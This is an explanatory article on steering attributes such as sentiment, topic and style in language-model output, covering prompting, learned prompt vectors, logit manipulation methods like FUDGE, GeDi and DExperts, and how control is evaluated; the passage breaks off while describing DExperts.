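# Controlling the attributes of generated text with prompts, logit manipulation and reward-based fine-tuning

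## What does it mean to control an attribute of generated text?

Controlled text generation means making a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text with an attribute the user has chosen, such as a positive sentiment, a sports topic, a formal style or a length of under fifty words. A user can ask for the attribute in the prompt, which is the text the model receives. A programmer can alter the model's scores for possible next words while it writes, and a developer can train the model further with a reward for texts that have the attribute.

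### How a language model writes

A language model estimates what comes next in an unfinished text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate a single step with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives each word a raw score, or logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

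$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponentials of the four logits are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to roughly 7.49. Dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Raising one token's logit therefore makes that token more likely and every other token less likely.

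The program then has to pick a token. It usually draws one at random according to the probabilities, because always taking the most probable token tends to produce generic, repetitive text. "All" is then drawn with a probability of about 0.44. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax makes the draw more or less predictable. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and the probability of "that" falls to 0.02, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The program adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end.

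Because the draw is random, the same input gives different texts on different runs, and success at control is a percentage. There is also a mismatch of scale. Sadness belongs to a whole story, but the model picks one token at a time. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the task as

$$P(X \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C)$$

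where $X$ is a text of $n$ tokens, $x_{<i}$ is everything before token $i$, and $C$ is the wanted attribute. Without $C$ the formula describes ordinary generation. With it, the probability of each token has to reflect an attribute that may only show once much more of the text exists.

A neural network computes the logits using its weights, which are numbers set during training. Large models have billions or even trillions of weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers have the network predict each next token in enormous amounts of text and adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A prompt, the text that a user gives the finished model, changes what the network computes on that occasion but does not change the weights.

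### Soft and hard attributes

A short program can check whether a text has exactly five words, contains the word "server" or follows a given file format, but not whether it is ironic. Liang and colleagues call the first kind of control hard and the second soft, and they count sentiment, style and topic among the soft attributes. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) makes nearly the same distinction between structural constraints, such as "exactly 2 verbs" and "exactly 0 pronouns", and stylistic ones, such as sensationalist news and exciting stories.

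A character's morality is harder to identify because no particular vocabulary signals it. A story can describe a dreadful act in polite and cheerful language, so a reader has to judge the character from the events. In *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022) tried to generate stories whose main character is good, neutral or evil. They took this scheme from fantasy role-playing games and describe it as an oversimplification.

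Soft attributes also come in degrees. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) gives an example in which a user raises the strength of "enthusiastic" on an announcement of a campus event. At the lowest setting, the announcement is a plain notice. As the setting rises, an exclamation mark appears, and eventually the text opens with "Get ready to make a difference". It isn't obvious at which step the notice becomes enthusiastic, and any yes-or-no measure needs a cutoff.

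Hard attributes also require some of these decisions, though fewer. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) compares twelve systems on shared data, and one of its tasks is to include four given keywords in a text. Llama 2 70B Chat, given a plain instruction and no examples, included at least one keyword in about 90% of its texts and all four in about 28%. How well the model appears to perform therefore depends heavily on whether success means including one keyword or all four.

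### Where the three methods act

Prompt engineering changes the input through the user's choice of wording, instructions and examples. A few-shot prompt includes a few worked examples, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. Logit manipulation changes the next-token scores after the network computes them and before a token is sampled. It often uses an attribute classifier, a model that estimates how likely a finished or unfinished text is to have the attribute. Reward-based fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that its texts score higher on some reward. The reward often comes from a second model, called a reward model, which usually learns to score texts from human choices between pairs of them. The method is then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate example texts.

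Some methods don't fit neatly into one of these three categories. Lorandi and Belz class four of their twelve systems as hybrids. One of them, GeDi, fine-tunes a helper model and uses it to shift the writing model's scores. The writing model's weights don't change, so for most purposes GeDi belongs with logit manipulation, even though the helper model needs training. Liang and colleagues also list methods that alter the network's internal activations during generation, which fit none of the three categories.

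### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model, which has only been pretrained, does not reliably do what a prompt asks. Jurafsky and Martin give two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." These outputs are reasonable predictions, since a document that contains one exercise may well contain another, but they don't help the person asking.

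Developers fix this with further training. They assemble tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and train the model to predict the responses. Usually they then train it on preferences, so that it favours responses that people (or another model) chose over those they rejected. The result is an instruction-tuned model. Many developers add a stage that rewards answers a program can verify, and this stage now includes training on hard attributes. In a typical exercise, the model must write an essay with three given keywords and more than 30 sentences. "Unaligned" here means only that a model is a base model.

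"Prompting" covers two different activities, and a finding about one is little evidence about the other. With a base model, the user writes the beginning of a document whose likely continuation has the attribute, such as the first line of a glowing review. With an instruction-tuned model, the user asks for the attribute directly. Castricato and colleagues prompted GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model. Ashok and Póczos gave their zero-shot prompts only to instruction-tuned models, and for sentiment they told the models to continue the text and make it positive.

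Control over attributes moved from fixed labels to ordinary written instructions in about three years. In September 2019, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) presented a model with 1.63 billion parameters (its trained numbers) that had learned from text with labels, called control codes, at the front. Given the code "Horror" and the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene with screams and a spider. Given "Reviews" and the same opening, it wrote a satisfied customer's verdict on a kitchen tool. But the developers had to choose the codes before training. *Plug and Play Language Models*, from December 2019, offered a way to steer an existing model without retraining it. In its comparison with CTRL, two of its seven topics (military and space) had no match among CTRL's roughly 50 codes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT,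 a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow a broad range of written instructions. Later assistants also follow written instructions, and most users now control attributes by describing them in ordinary words.

### How to tell whether control has worked

Controlling an attribute means making the text have that attribute while keeping the text as good as it would otherwise have been. Liang and colleagues break this quality down into fluency, helpfulness and diversity. They give the example of an answer about gardening that reads "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical.

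Either aim is easy if one gives up the other. Suppose someone requests a positive review of a café and two systems return these invented texts:

- Text A: "Great coffee great staff lovely great happy best coffee wonderful great."
- Text B: "I only came in to get out of the rain, and I was still there when they put the chairs on the tables."

Which text scores higher depends on the measure. Text A is full of positive words but is barely English. Text B reads well, and most people would gather that the writer liked the place, even though it contains no words of praise.

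The most common measure is control effectiveness, the share of texts that a judge, usually an attribute classifier, labels as having the requested attribute. Text A would almost certainly pass. Text B might fail, particularly if the classifier was trained on reviews that state their opinions outright. In Lorandi and Belz's results for GeDi on sentiment, one classifier labelled 97.6% of its texts as having the right sentiment and another 81.0%. That difference moves GeDi from ahead of its closest rival to well behind it. The stricter classifier was also the least accurate when Lorandi and Belz tried it on ordinary customer reviews (85.7% correct, against 95.2% for the other), so a stricter classifier isn't necessarily better. They average three classifiers, which seems a sensible precaution.

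Guessing alone yields 50% accuracy when there are two possible sentiments and 25% when there are four topics. When a user wants two attributes at once, averaging their accuracies can overstate how often a system gets both right. Llama 2 with a zero-shot prompt, for example, averaged 71.6% over sentiment and topic but got both right in only 48.4% of texts. A classifier is also an unreliable measure of a system that used the same classifier, or a closely related one, to steer its output. Jurafsky and Martin cite Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

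Fluency needs its own measure, and one option is perplexity, which is low when a separate language model assigns the text high probability. Perplexity is a rough stand-in for good English, and it penalises unusual sentences even when they are well written. An alternative called SLOR corrects for how rare the individual words are. The two measures can rank the same system very differently. Among thirteen entries for sentiment control, Falcon 40B Instruct with a zero-shot prompt came eleventh on perplexity and fifth on SLOR. Diversity is simpler to measure, as the share of words or short phrases that are not repeats.

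These measures can diverge widely in a real system. In Lorandi and Belz's topic test, CTRL had the best SLOR score but produced the requested topic only 41% of the time. It also repeated itself far more than any other system. Some of its low topic accuracy may come from mismatched labels, since CTRL's closest code to "sports" was "fitness".

Human readers can replace the classifier. One approach is to test whether they recognize the attribute. Castricato and colleagues showed 25 people story segments and asked them to pick the best-fitting label from a list. The score is the share of answers that match the attribute the system was meant to produce. Readers aren't told what that attribute was, so they can't simply agree with it. Text B would probably do well, but so would Text A, because the test doesn't measure how good the writing is.

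Ashok and Póczos had three crowd workers rate each text from 1 to 10, once for fluency and once for the attribute. Positive continuations written by one of the researchers averaged 8.04, while those from the base model Mistral, with no attempt at control, averaged 7.26. The difference is only 0.78, with a stated margin of ±0.51, so small gaps between methods on this scale deserve little weight.

In a paired comparison, a judge sees two texts and picks one, and a system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The win rate depends heavily on the question judges are asked. Text B wins easily on "which is better?" but could lose on "which is more positive?". The win rate also depends on the opponent. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3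 was given a few-shot prompt.

Results from human judges also depend on how much the judges agree. Castricato and colleagues report average agreement of 0.74, and 0.58 for stories meant to be rich in imagery. Low agreement may mean that the texts were muddled or that the attribute was vague, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone. Some agreement is also due to chance, since two people who pick at random from three labels will agree a third of the time.

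Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares texts in their place. Jurafsky and Martin advise checking the judge against expert humans on a small sample. In a useful design, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate fluency from 1 to 5 and, under a separate instruction, classify sentiment, topic and formality even where the text is repetitive or broken. Under those rules, Text A would succeed on sentiment but score near the bottom for fluency.

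## How does a prompt steer the text?

Each next-token probability depends on all the text so far, so a prompt changes which continuations are probable without changing the model's weights. This is called conditioning. For example, "She never saw him again" is more probable after the opening of a tragedy than after the opening of a cake recipe. The effect lasts only while the prompt is part of the model's input. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) describes even what a model learns from examples in a prompt as transient.

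### Conditioning as a guess about the source

Pretraining texts come from many kinds of writers, and good predictions for a horror story differ from good predictions for a press release. The text so far is the only evidence of which kind of writer produced it. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, describe the ideal predictor for such a mixture. If there is a limited number of sources, its predictions are

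$$p(x \mid s) = \sum_{\tau} p(x \mid \tau)\, p(\tau \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $x$ is the continuation and $\tau$ is a kind of source, such as writers of sad stories. The prompt changes only $p(\tau \mid s)$, the weight given to each kind of source. It does not affect $p(x \mid \tau)$, which describes how each kind of source writes.

Under this account, the best prompt can look odd. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with coins. Suppose a model has learned from sequences of coin flips, half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 70% of the time. A user wants it to imitate the 70% coin and can supply five flips as a prompt. Four heads and a tail are close to that coin's average, and they make it 56 times as likely as the other coin. Five heads make it 525 times as likely, although the 70% coin would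 produce them only about one time in six. If the other coin had landed heads 90% of the time, five heads would have made that coin the more likely one. So the best prompt depends on what else was in the training data, which users of a commercial model rarely know.

Wenliang and colleagues point out that the same set-up could generate simple film reviews, with sentiment replacing the coin's bias and adjectives replacing the flips. By analogy, the most effective prompt for a sad story may be more extreme than any typical sad story. Most of their experiments used small networks and strings of two symbols, so the results give a reason to expect that effective prompts for large models will be odd, but don't show how odd.

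### One request, three prompts

Suppose someone wants a short sad story that begins "Ana found her brother's coat in the hall." There are at least three ways to put this to a model:

- **As a document to continue:** "From the anthology *Stories of Loss*. Our readers voted this the saddest story of the year. Ana found her brother's coat in the hall."
- **As a few-shot prompt:** two or three first lines, each with a complete sad story after it, and then Ana's line with the story missing.
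- **As an instruction:** "Write a short sad story that begins with the line 'Ana found her brother's coat in the hall.'"

The anthology prompt contains no instruction. It relies on the pretraining data, where sad stories tended to follow headings like this one. The user has to decide where the story ends. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the report on a small base model called phi-1.5, warns that the model often fails to stop properly and sometimes continues with text in the style of its training data.

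A few-shot prompt relies on the model's ability to continue a pattern. The examples convey the story's length, format and mood, including qualities the user might struggle to describe. But someone has to find or write the examples, and the model can copy features the user didn't mean to request, so if every example contains a funeral, Ana's story probably will too.

A zero-shot instruction is the shortest of the three and relies most on what developers did after pretraining.

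### Why instructions work

Base models respond to instructions to some degree. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) notes that a description of the task sometimes works nearly as well as examples. But in ordinary text, an answer is only one of the things that can follow an instruction. GPT-3's full reply to the request about the moon landing, reproduced in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), was a list of four similar requests. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

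An instruction-tuned model still completes text, but its training makes an answer the probable continuation of a question, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains. Developers also put the training conversations into a fixed format called a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins. After this training, the marker that opens a reply is strong evidence that an answer comes next. The template usually also has a place for a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

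A base model has not been trained on text that uses these markers this way. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, produced gibberish when given prompts in the chat format.

Modern prompting therefore works partly because of fine-tuning. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.7 on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as limits on length and required keywords. After further training with rewards for following such instructions, it scored 89.1. The base version had no initial score because it had no chat template, but it reached 87.8 after the same reward training. The amount of training data also matters. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), smaller sets of selected examples improved results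 on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full set remained best for IFEval.

Pretraining still supplies most of the underlying ability. OpenAI described its fine-tuning of GPT-3 as a way to unlock abilities that the model already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. The fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, users seldom gave the base model plain instructions, so OpenAI's contractors had to write the first ones. A user who now types "make it sadder" and gets a sadder story is relying on fine-tuning and human labour that they don't see.

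A prompt that helps a base model can make an instruction-tuned model worse. URIAL is a fixed prompt of rules and worked examples that makes a base model behave more like an assistant. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) found that using it with an instruction-tuned model lowered the quality of the model's answers, and that more examples lowered it further. When the prompt contained example questions without their answers, the model sometimes answered all of them. Few-shot examples can still be useful for a style that is hard to describe, but they don't always improve on a plain request.

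### Writing a prompt by hand

The user writes a prompt, samples several texts, reads them, rewords the prompt to fix what went wrong, and samples again. The first version of the request about Ana might produce stories that are sad for two paragraphs but end in a reunion. If the user adds "no happy ending", somebody might die in every story, so the user rewords the prompt again.

Small changes to a prompt's wording can affect how well a model performs. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), which tests whether models answer from a passage even when it contains a false statement, adding "Answer with one word only" raised scores by 4 to 12 points, depending on the model. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that merely rewording a request can also lower scores. In *From Instruction to Output*, a survey of prompting, Zaib and Alhazmi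 (2026) warn that requests for several stylistic attributes at once often conflict, so that the text favours one at the expense of the rest.

One sample is not enough to judge a prompt, and even three may not be. If a prompt produces a sad story 80% of the time, three samples will all be sad about half the time, and the user may conclude that the prompt always works.

Desmond and Brachman (2024), in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, analysed 57 sessions, with 1,523 prompt edits, from IBM's internal platform for working with language models. The average session lasted 43 minutes, and users spent an average of 47 seconds on each edit. The most common kind of edit changed the wording but kept the meaning. About 11% of edits undid or redid an earlier one, which suggests that users lost track of what they had tried. In 22% of cases, users changed several things at once,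 which makes it hard to tell which change helped. Desmond and Brachman chose sessions with at least 20 prompts, so these figures describe sustained work and not the average request. The tasks were also mostly practical, such as writing code and answering questions.

Users in these sessions tried 3.6 different models on average. A prompt may not work as well after the user switches models, or after a company updates a model it provides over the internet. The user therefore has to sample and read new outputs to check the prompt, even if it turns out to need no change.

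In an earlier study, *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people without a background in AI to improve a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, and participants could change it only through its prompt. The researchers built a tool that collected conversations in which the chatbot went wrong and showed how a new prompt affected them. Participants mostly tried ideas as they occurred to them instead of testing systematically, and they generalised from single successes or failures. They also wrote to the chatbot much as they would to a person, and preferred giving it instructions to giving it examples.

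That preference was a handicap in 2022 and 2023, but it matters much less now that developers train models heavily on instructions. Judging a prompt by one conversation is still just as unreliable. People also kept working without guidance for at least a while. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of 16 people who used AI assistants to get help with software, participants called the prompt-writing guidelines unnecessary because they found it faster to keep rewording their own prompts. One participant thought the assistant worked like a search engine.

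### Letting a program write the prompt

A program can run the same cycle if it has a way to score the results. Several evolutionary methods from 2023 and 2024, such as EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, keep a population of prompts, use a language model to reword or combine them, and retain those that score well. Later methods have the language model reflect on the results before rewriting the prompts. One of these, *ReflectivePrompt* (2025), improved on earlier evolutionary methods across 33 datasets.

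Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a widely cited method of this kind. It needs a set of example tasks, a program that scores the outputs and, ideally, written feedback on what went wrong. It works as follows:

1. Start a pool with one simple prompt, and divide the examples into a set for feedback and a set for selection.
2. Take a prompt from the pool, run it on a few feedback examples, and collect the outputs, scores and comments.
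3. Give all of this to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

In step 2, the program draws from the prompts that hold the best score on at least one selection example, rather than always taking the one with the highest average. If a prompt handles an unusual case well, its contents can still carry over into later prompts. Over four tasks, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points, while always rewriting the current best prompt gained 6.1.

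Across six tasks, GEPA raised the average score of the open model Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. With Qwen3 8B, it also beat a reinforcement learning method on five of the six tasks. Some of the prompts grew from one sentence to a page of detailed instructions. MIPROv2, an earlier optimiser that searches for instructions and few-shot examples together, gained less than half as much on GPT-4.1 Mini and produced longer prompts. Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's advantage over MIPROv2 partly to recent models being better at following instructions, so automatic prompting also benefits from developers' fine-tuning.

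These results are weaker evidence about controlling attributes than the averages suggest, because none of the six tasks involved sentiment or style. The closest was IFBench, which tests instructions a program can check. Gains there were small, from 36.9 to 38.6 for Qwen3 8B and from 47.8 to 52.7 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The largest gains came from questions that require information from several documents, where a page of directions can explain a whole procedure. An optimiser has less to add to a prompt that asks for sad text, because "sad" already conveys most of what the user means.

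For Ana's story, the scorer would have to be an attribute classifier, an LLM judge or a person, and the optimiser would find prompts whose outputs score highly. If a classifier's score depends mainly on words like "grief" and "tears", the best-scoring prompt may well be one that asks for many of them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding human explanations to the feedback where people are available to write them. This could help, but it brings back some of the labour the program was meant to save.

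Automatic prompt optimisation needs many runs. GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 per task with Qwen3 8B, most of them to compare candidate prompts rather than to find ideas for new ones. The optimised prompts carry over between models to some extent. Those GEPA optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

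The exact wording of the best prompt found in a search is not very meaningful. Even when Wenliang and colleagues checked every possible prompt for their coin-flip models, different samples of data often produced different best prompts, and more data did not always help. Many prompts were nearly as good as the best, so small chance differences between samples decided which one scored highest. The researchers note that prompt searches on large models typically use batches of only about 200 examples.

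### Learned prompt vectors

A prompt can consist of numbers instead of words, because the network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and can also process lists that match no token. Two methods from 2021 use this. In prompt tuning, a developer places a few trainable embeddings in front of the text. Prefix tuning also adds trainable vectors at every layer of the network, though some researchers use "prefix tuning" for both methods. Zaib and Alhazmi describe the two methods as a middle ground between written prompts and full retraining.

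To train such a prompt for sadness, a developer collects $K$ sad stories and looks for the vectors $s$ that make those stories most probable:

$$\min_{s} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{n} -\log P_\theta(x^k_n \mid s,\, x^k_{<n})$$

Here $x^k_n$ is token $n$ of story $k$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which stay fixed. The program puts the current vectors in front of a story, measures how improbable the model makes each actual token, calculates which small change to each number in $s$ would reduce the total, and makes that change. It repeats this over many stories. With twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each, it adjusts about 82,000 numbers, while the model has billions of weights. The method needs example texts but no scorer. It also needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't give. The resulting prompt is not readable by people.

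Genewein and colleagues tested what such vectors can do that tokens can't. They trained small networks on coins of every possible bias and then tried to adapt them to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six trained vectors made the networks' predictions essentially optimal. The best sequence of six real flips, which they found by trying them all, did worse because after one head in six flips, an ideal predictor puts the chance of heads at 25%, and the next few flips can still move that estimate a lot. Trained vectors can put the network into a state that no short sequence of flips would produce. The vectors even made untrained Transformers predict fairly well, which conditioning on pretraining data cannot explain.

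The vectors had limits too. No kind of prefix made the networks optimal when the target was an even mixture of two coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, although training the weights could. A prompt narrows down the possible sources, and here it would have had to leave exactly two equally likely. This limit may not matter much for text, since someone who wants half the stories sad and half cheerful can alternate between two prompts.

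A more practical limit concerns skills the model never learned. Petrov and colleagues (2024), cited by Genewein and colleagues, found that prefix tuning can bring out skills from pretraining but can't teach new ones. Sadness, formality and most familiar styles are plentiful in pretraining data, so some prompt should be able to produce them. It is harder to predict whether a prompt can produce a style that combines familiar elements in a new way, because developers seldom know exactly what a large model has already learned.

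## How does changing the next-token scores steer the text?

A prompt changes the next-token probabilities indirectly, through the input. Logit manipulation changes them directly, just before the program picks a token.

### A fixed bias on chosen words

The simplest version, usually called logit bias, adds a constant to the logits of chosen tokens at every step. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, "that" has a logit of −0.5 and a probability of 8%. Adding 2 to its logit raises the probability to 39%. Adding a very large negative number bans the token.

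Changing the scores of chosen tokens works for controlling specific words but works badly for controlling meaning. A user who never wants to see "server" can ban the tokens that spell it, though the ban also has to cover the plural, the capitalised form and any other way of splitting the word into tokens. Someone who wants a sad story might raise the scores of "grief" and "tears", but many sad stories contain neither word, and the same bias also favours "she tears open the envelope". The bias is also just as strong after the story has mentioned tears five times, so the word keeps coming back.

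Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, tested a fixed bias as a baseline for topic control. For each of seven topics, they added a constant to the logits of a list of words in GPT-2 Medium, a small base model. The model often just repeated the list. Crowd workers judged 49% of its texts to be on topic, against 75% for Yang and Klein's proposed method, and rated their fluency at 2.50 out of 5, against 4.21. The biased model also used fewer related words from outside the list than the same model without steering (an average of 0.14 per text, against 0.22), so the bias had produced the listed words without producing the topic.

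### Weighing each token by the attribute

A better method adjusts each token's score according to how likely the text is to end up with the attribute if that token comes next. Bayes' rule gives the exact adjustment. Write $x_{<t}$ for the text so far, $x_t$ for a candidate token and $a$ for the attribute. Then

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t)}{P(a \mid x_{<t})}$$

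The first factor on top is the model's ordinary next-token probability. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute, given the text so far and the candidate. An attribute classifier can estimate it. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and rescale the results to add up to 1. Most systems also add a strength $w$:

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(a \mid x_{<t}, x_t)^{\,w}$$

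The program adds $w$ times the logarithm of the classifier's estimate to each token's logit. This amount changes with the text, unlike a fixed bias. A reward model's score can replace the classifier's estimate in much the same way.

Suppose a restaurant review has reached "The soup was" and the model gives "delicious" a probability of 0.2, "fine" 0.5 and "awful" 0.3. The classifier puts the chance of a positive review at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for these words. With $w = 1$, multiplying each word's probability by the classifier's estimate gives 0.18, 0.25 and 0.03, which add up to 0.46. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 0.39, 0.54 and 0.07. Setting $w = 3$ cubes the classifier's estimates to 0.729, 0.125 and 0.001, and the same calculation then gives 0.70, 0.30 and 0.00.

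| Strength $w$ | "delicious" | "fine" | "awful" | Estimated chance of a positive review | Perplexity under the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 46% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 63% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 78% | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 90% | 5.0 |

The last two columns show the trade-off between attribute strength and fluency. Going from no steering to $w = 1$ adds 17 percentage points to the chance of a positive review and hardly raises perplexity, because the program mostly avoids "awful". Going from $w = 3$ to $w = 10$ adds only 12 points and raises perplexity much more. By then nearly every review calls the soup delicious, so the reviews have also lost diversity.

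With three sensible candidates, every outcome is good English. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the classifier may score some that make no grammatical sense after "The soup was" higher than "delicious". The original model's probabilities keep the text fluent, and they matter less as $w$ grows. When $w$ is very large, one would expect café reviews like "Great coffee great staff lovely great happy".

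With $w = 1$ and a perfect classifier, the program would produce exactly the positive reviews that the model sometimes writes anyway, in the same relative proportions. Developers use higher values to compensate for real classifiers' mistakes, and often to get text that is more strongly positive than usual. Yang and Klein used $w = 1$ because any other value departs from Bayes' rule.

### Judging an unfinished text

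The classifier's estimate is the difficult part of the formula, because an ordinary classifier learns from complete texts but here has to classify a fragment. "Ana found her brother's coat in the hall" could open a story about a funeral or about a surprise visit, and the correct estimate depends on how the model tends to continue such openings. A fragment can also be misleading. "The food was not" suggests a complaint, but the next word could be "bad".

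FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, trains a small classifier on the beginnings of labelled texts. It cuts each text after the first token, after the second and so on, and gives every fragment the label of the complete text. A sad story of 200 tokens becomes 200 training examples, all labelled sad. If half the stories with a certain opening turn out sad, the classifier learns to assign sadness a probability of about 50% at that point and to make more certain predictions later. During generation, the classifier scores only the 200 most probable next tokens at each step to save computation.

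Because the classifier predicts the finished text, FUDGE can prepare for something several words ahead. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line of ten syllables in the right metre that rhymed and ended a sentence. After a line ending in "fear", the word "clear" would have fitted too early, at the eighth syllable. The system wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" in tenth place. It met all the conditions in 44% of 154 couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version of the same model and none for the original. (Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, mainly because the program that checked them didn't allow for archaic pronunciation or loose rhymes.)

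The classifier's training data should resemble what the writing model produces. For the couplets and the topics, Yang and Klein had GPT-2 Medium generate 10 million texts and trained the classifier on them. For formality, they used a public collection of formal and informal sentences, and steered a model that translates informal Spanish conversations into English. FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48, and the translations stayed about as accurate. A second model that rewrote the finished translations in a formal style raised the score to 0.97, but the usual measure of translation accuracy fell by more than half.

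### Comparing two models instead of training a classifier

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, get the estimate in a different way. They train one small language model on labelled texts with a code at the front, such as "positive" or "negative", much as Keskar and colleagues did for CTRL. Such a class-conditional model can say how probable a text is under each code. If both codes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns this into a classifier:

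$$P(a \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\prod_{j} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, a)}{\prod_{j} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, a) + \prod_{j} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, \bar a)}$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text including the candidate token, and $\bar a$ is the opposite attribute. Suppose the text so far is neutral, and "delicious" has a probability of 1.8% under the positive code and 0.2% under the negative one. The estimate for "delicious" is 0.9. Language models already assign probabilities to unfinished text, so no classifier has to judge a fragment directly.

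This also takes much less computing than using an ordinary classifier, which would have to read the text again with each candidate added, tens of thousands of times per token. GeDi runs its small model twice per token, once with each code, and gets an estimate for the whole vocabulary. Krause and colleagues also adjust the formula for the length of the text, use a strength above 1 and discard candidates with low estimates. They train the small model partly as a classifier, because models trained only to predict text tend to classify less accurately.

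Comparing the two codes also helps keep the small model's subject matter out of the steered text. A model trained on film reviews is likely to produce "cinematic" under either code, so the word gets an estimate near 0.5 and is neither favoured nor penalised. Krause and colleagues tested this on the openings of 50 book chapters. When they sampled directly from the small model with the positive code, annotators thought 61% of the texts resembled film reviews. When the same model steered GPT2-XL, a base model more than four times its size, the figure was 2%. On a scale from 1 to 5, annotators rated positivity at 3.18 for GPT2-XL alone, 3.65 with positive steering and 1.98 with negative steering, and they found the positively steered texts as book-like as the unsteered ones. Castricato and colleagues later tried GeDi with readers of stories.

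Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, leave out the classifier altogether. They fine-tune one small model on texts with the attribute (the expert) and another on texts with its opposite (the anti-expert), and add the difference between their logits to those of the writing model:

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\right)$$

Here $z_t$, $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the logits of the writing model, the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ is the strength. This amounts to multiplying each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power $\alpha$.

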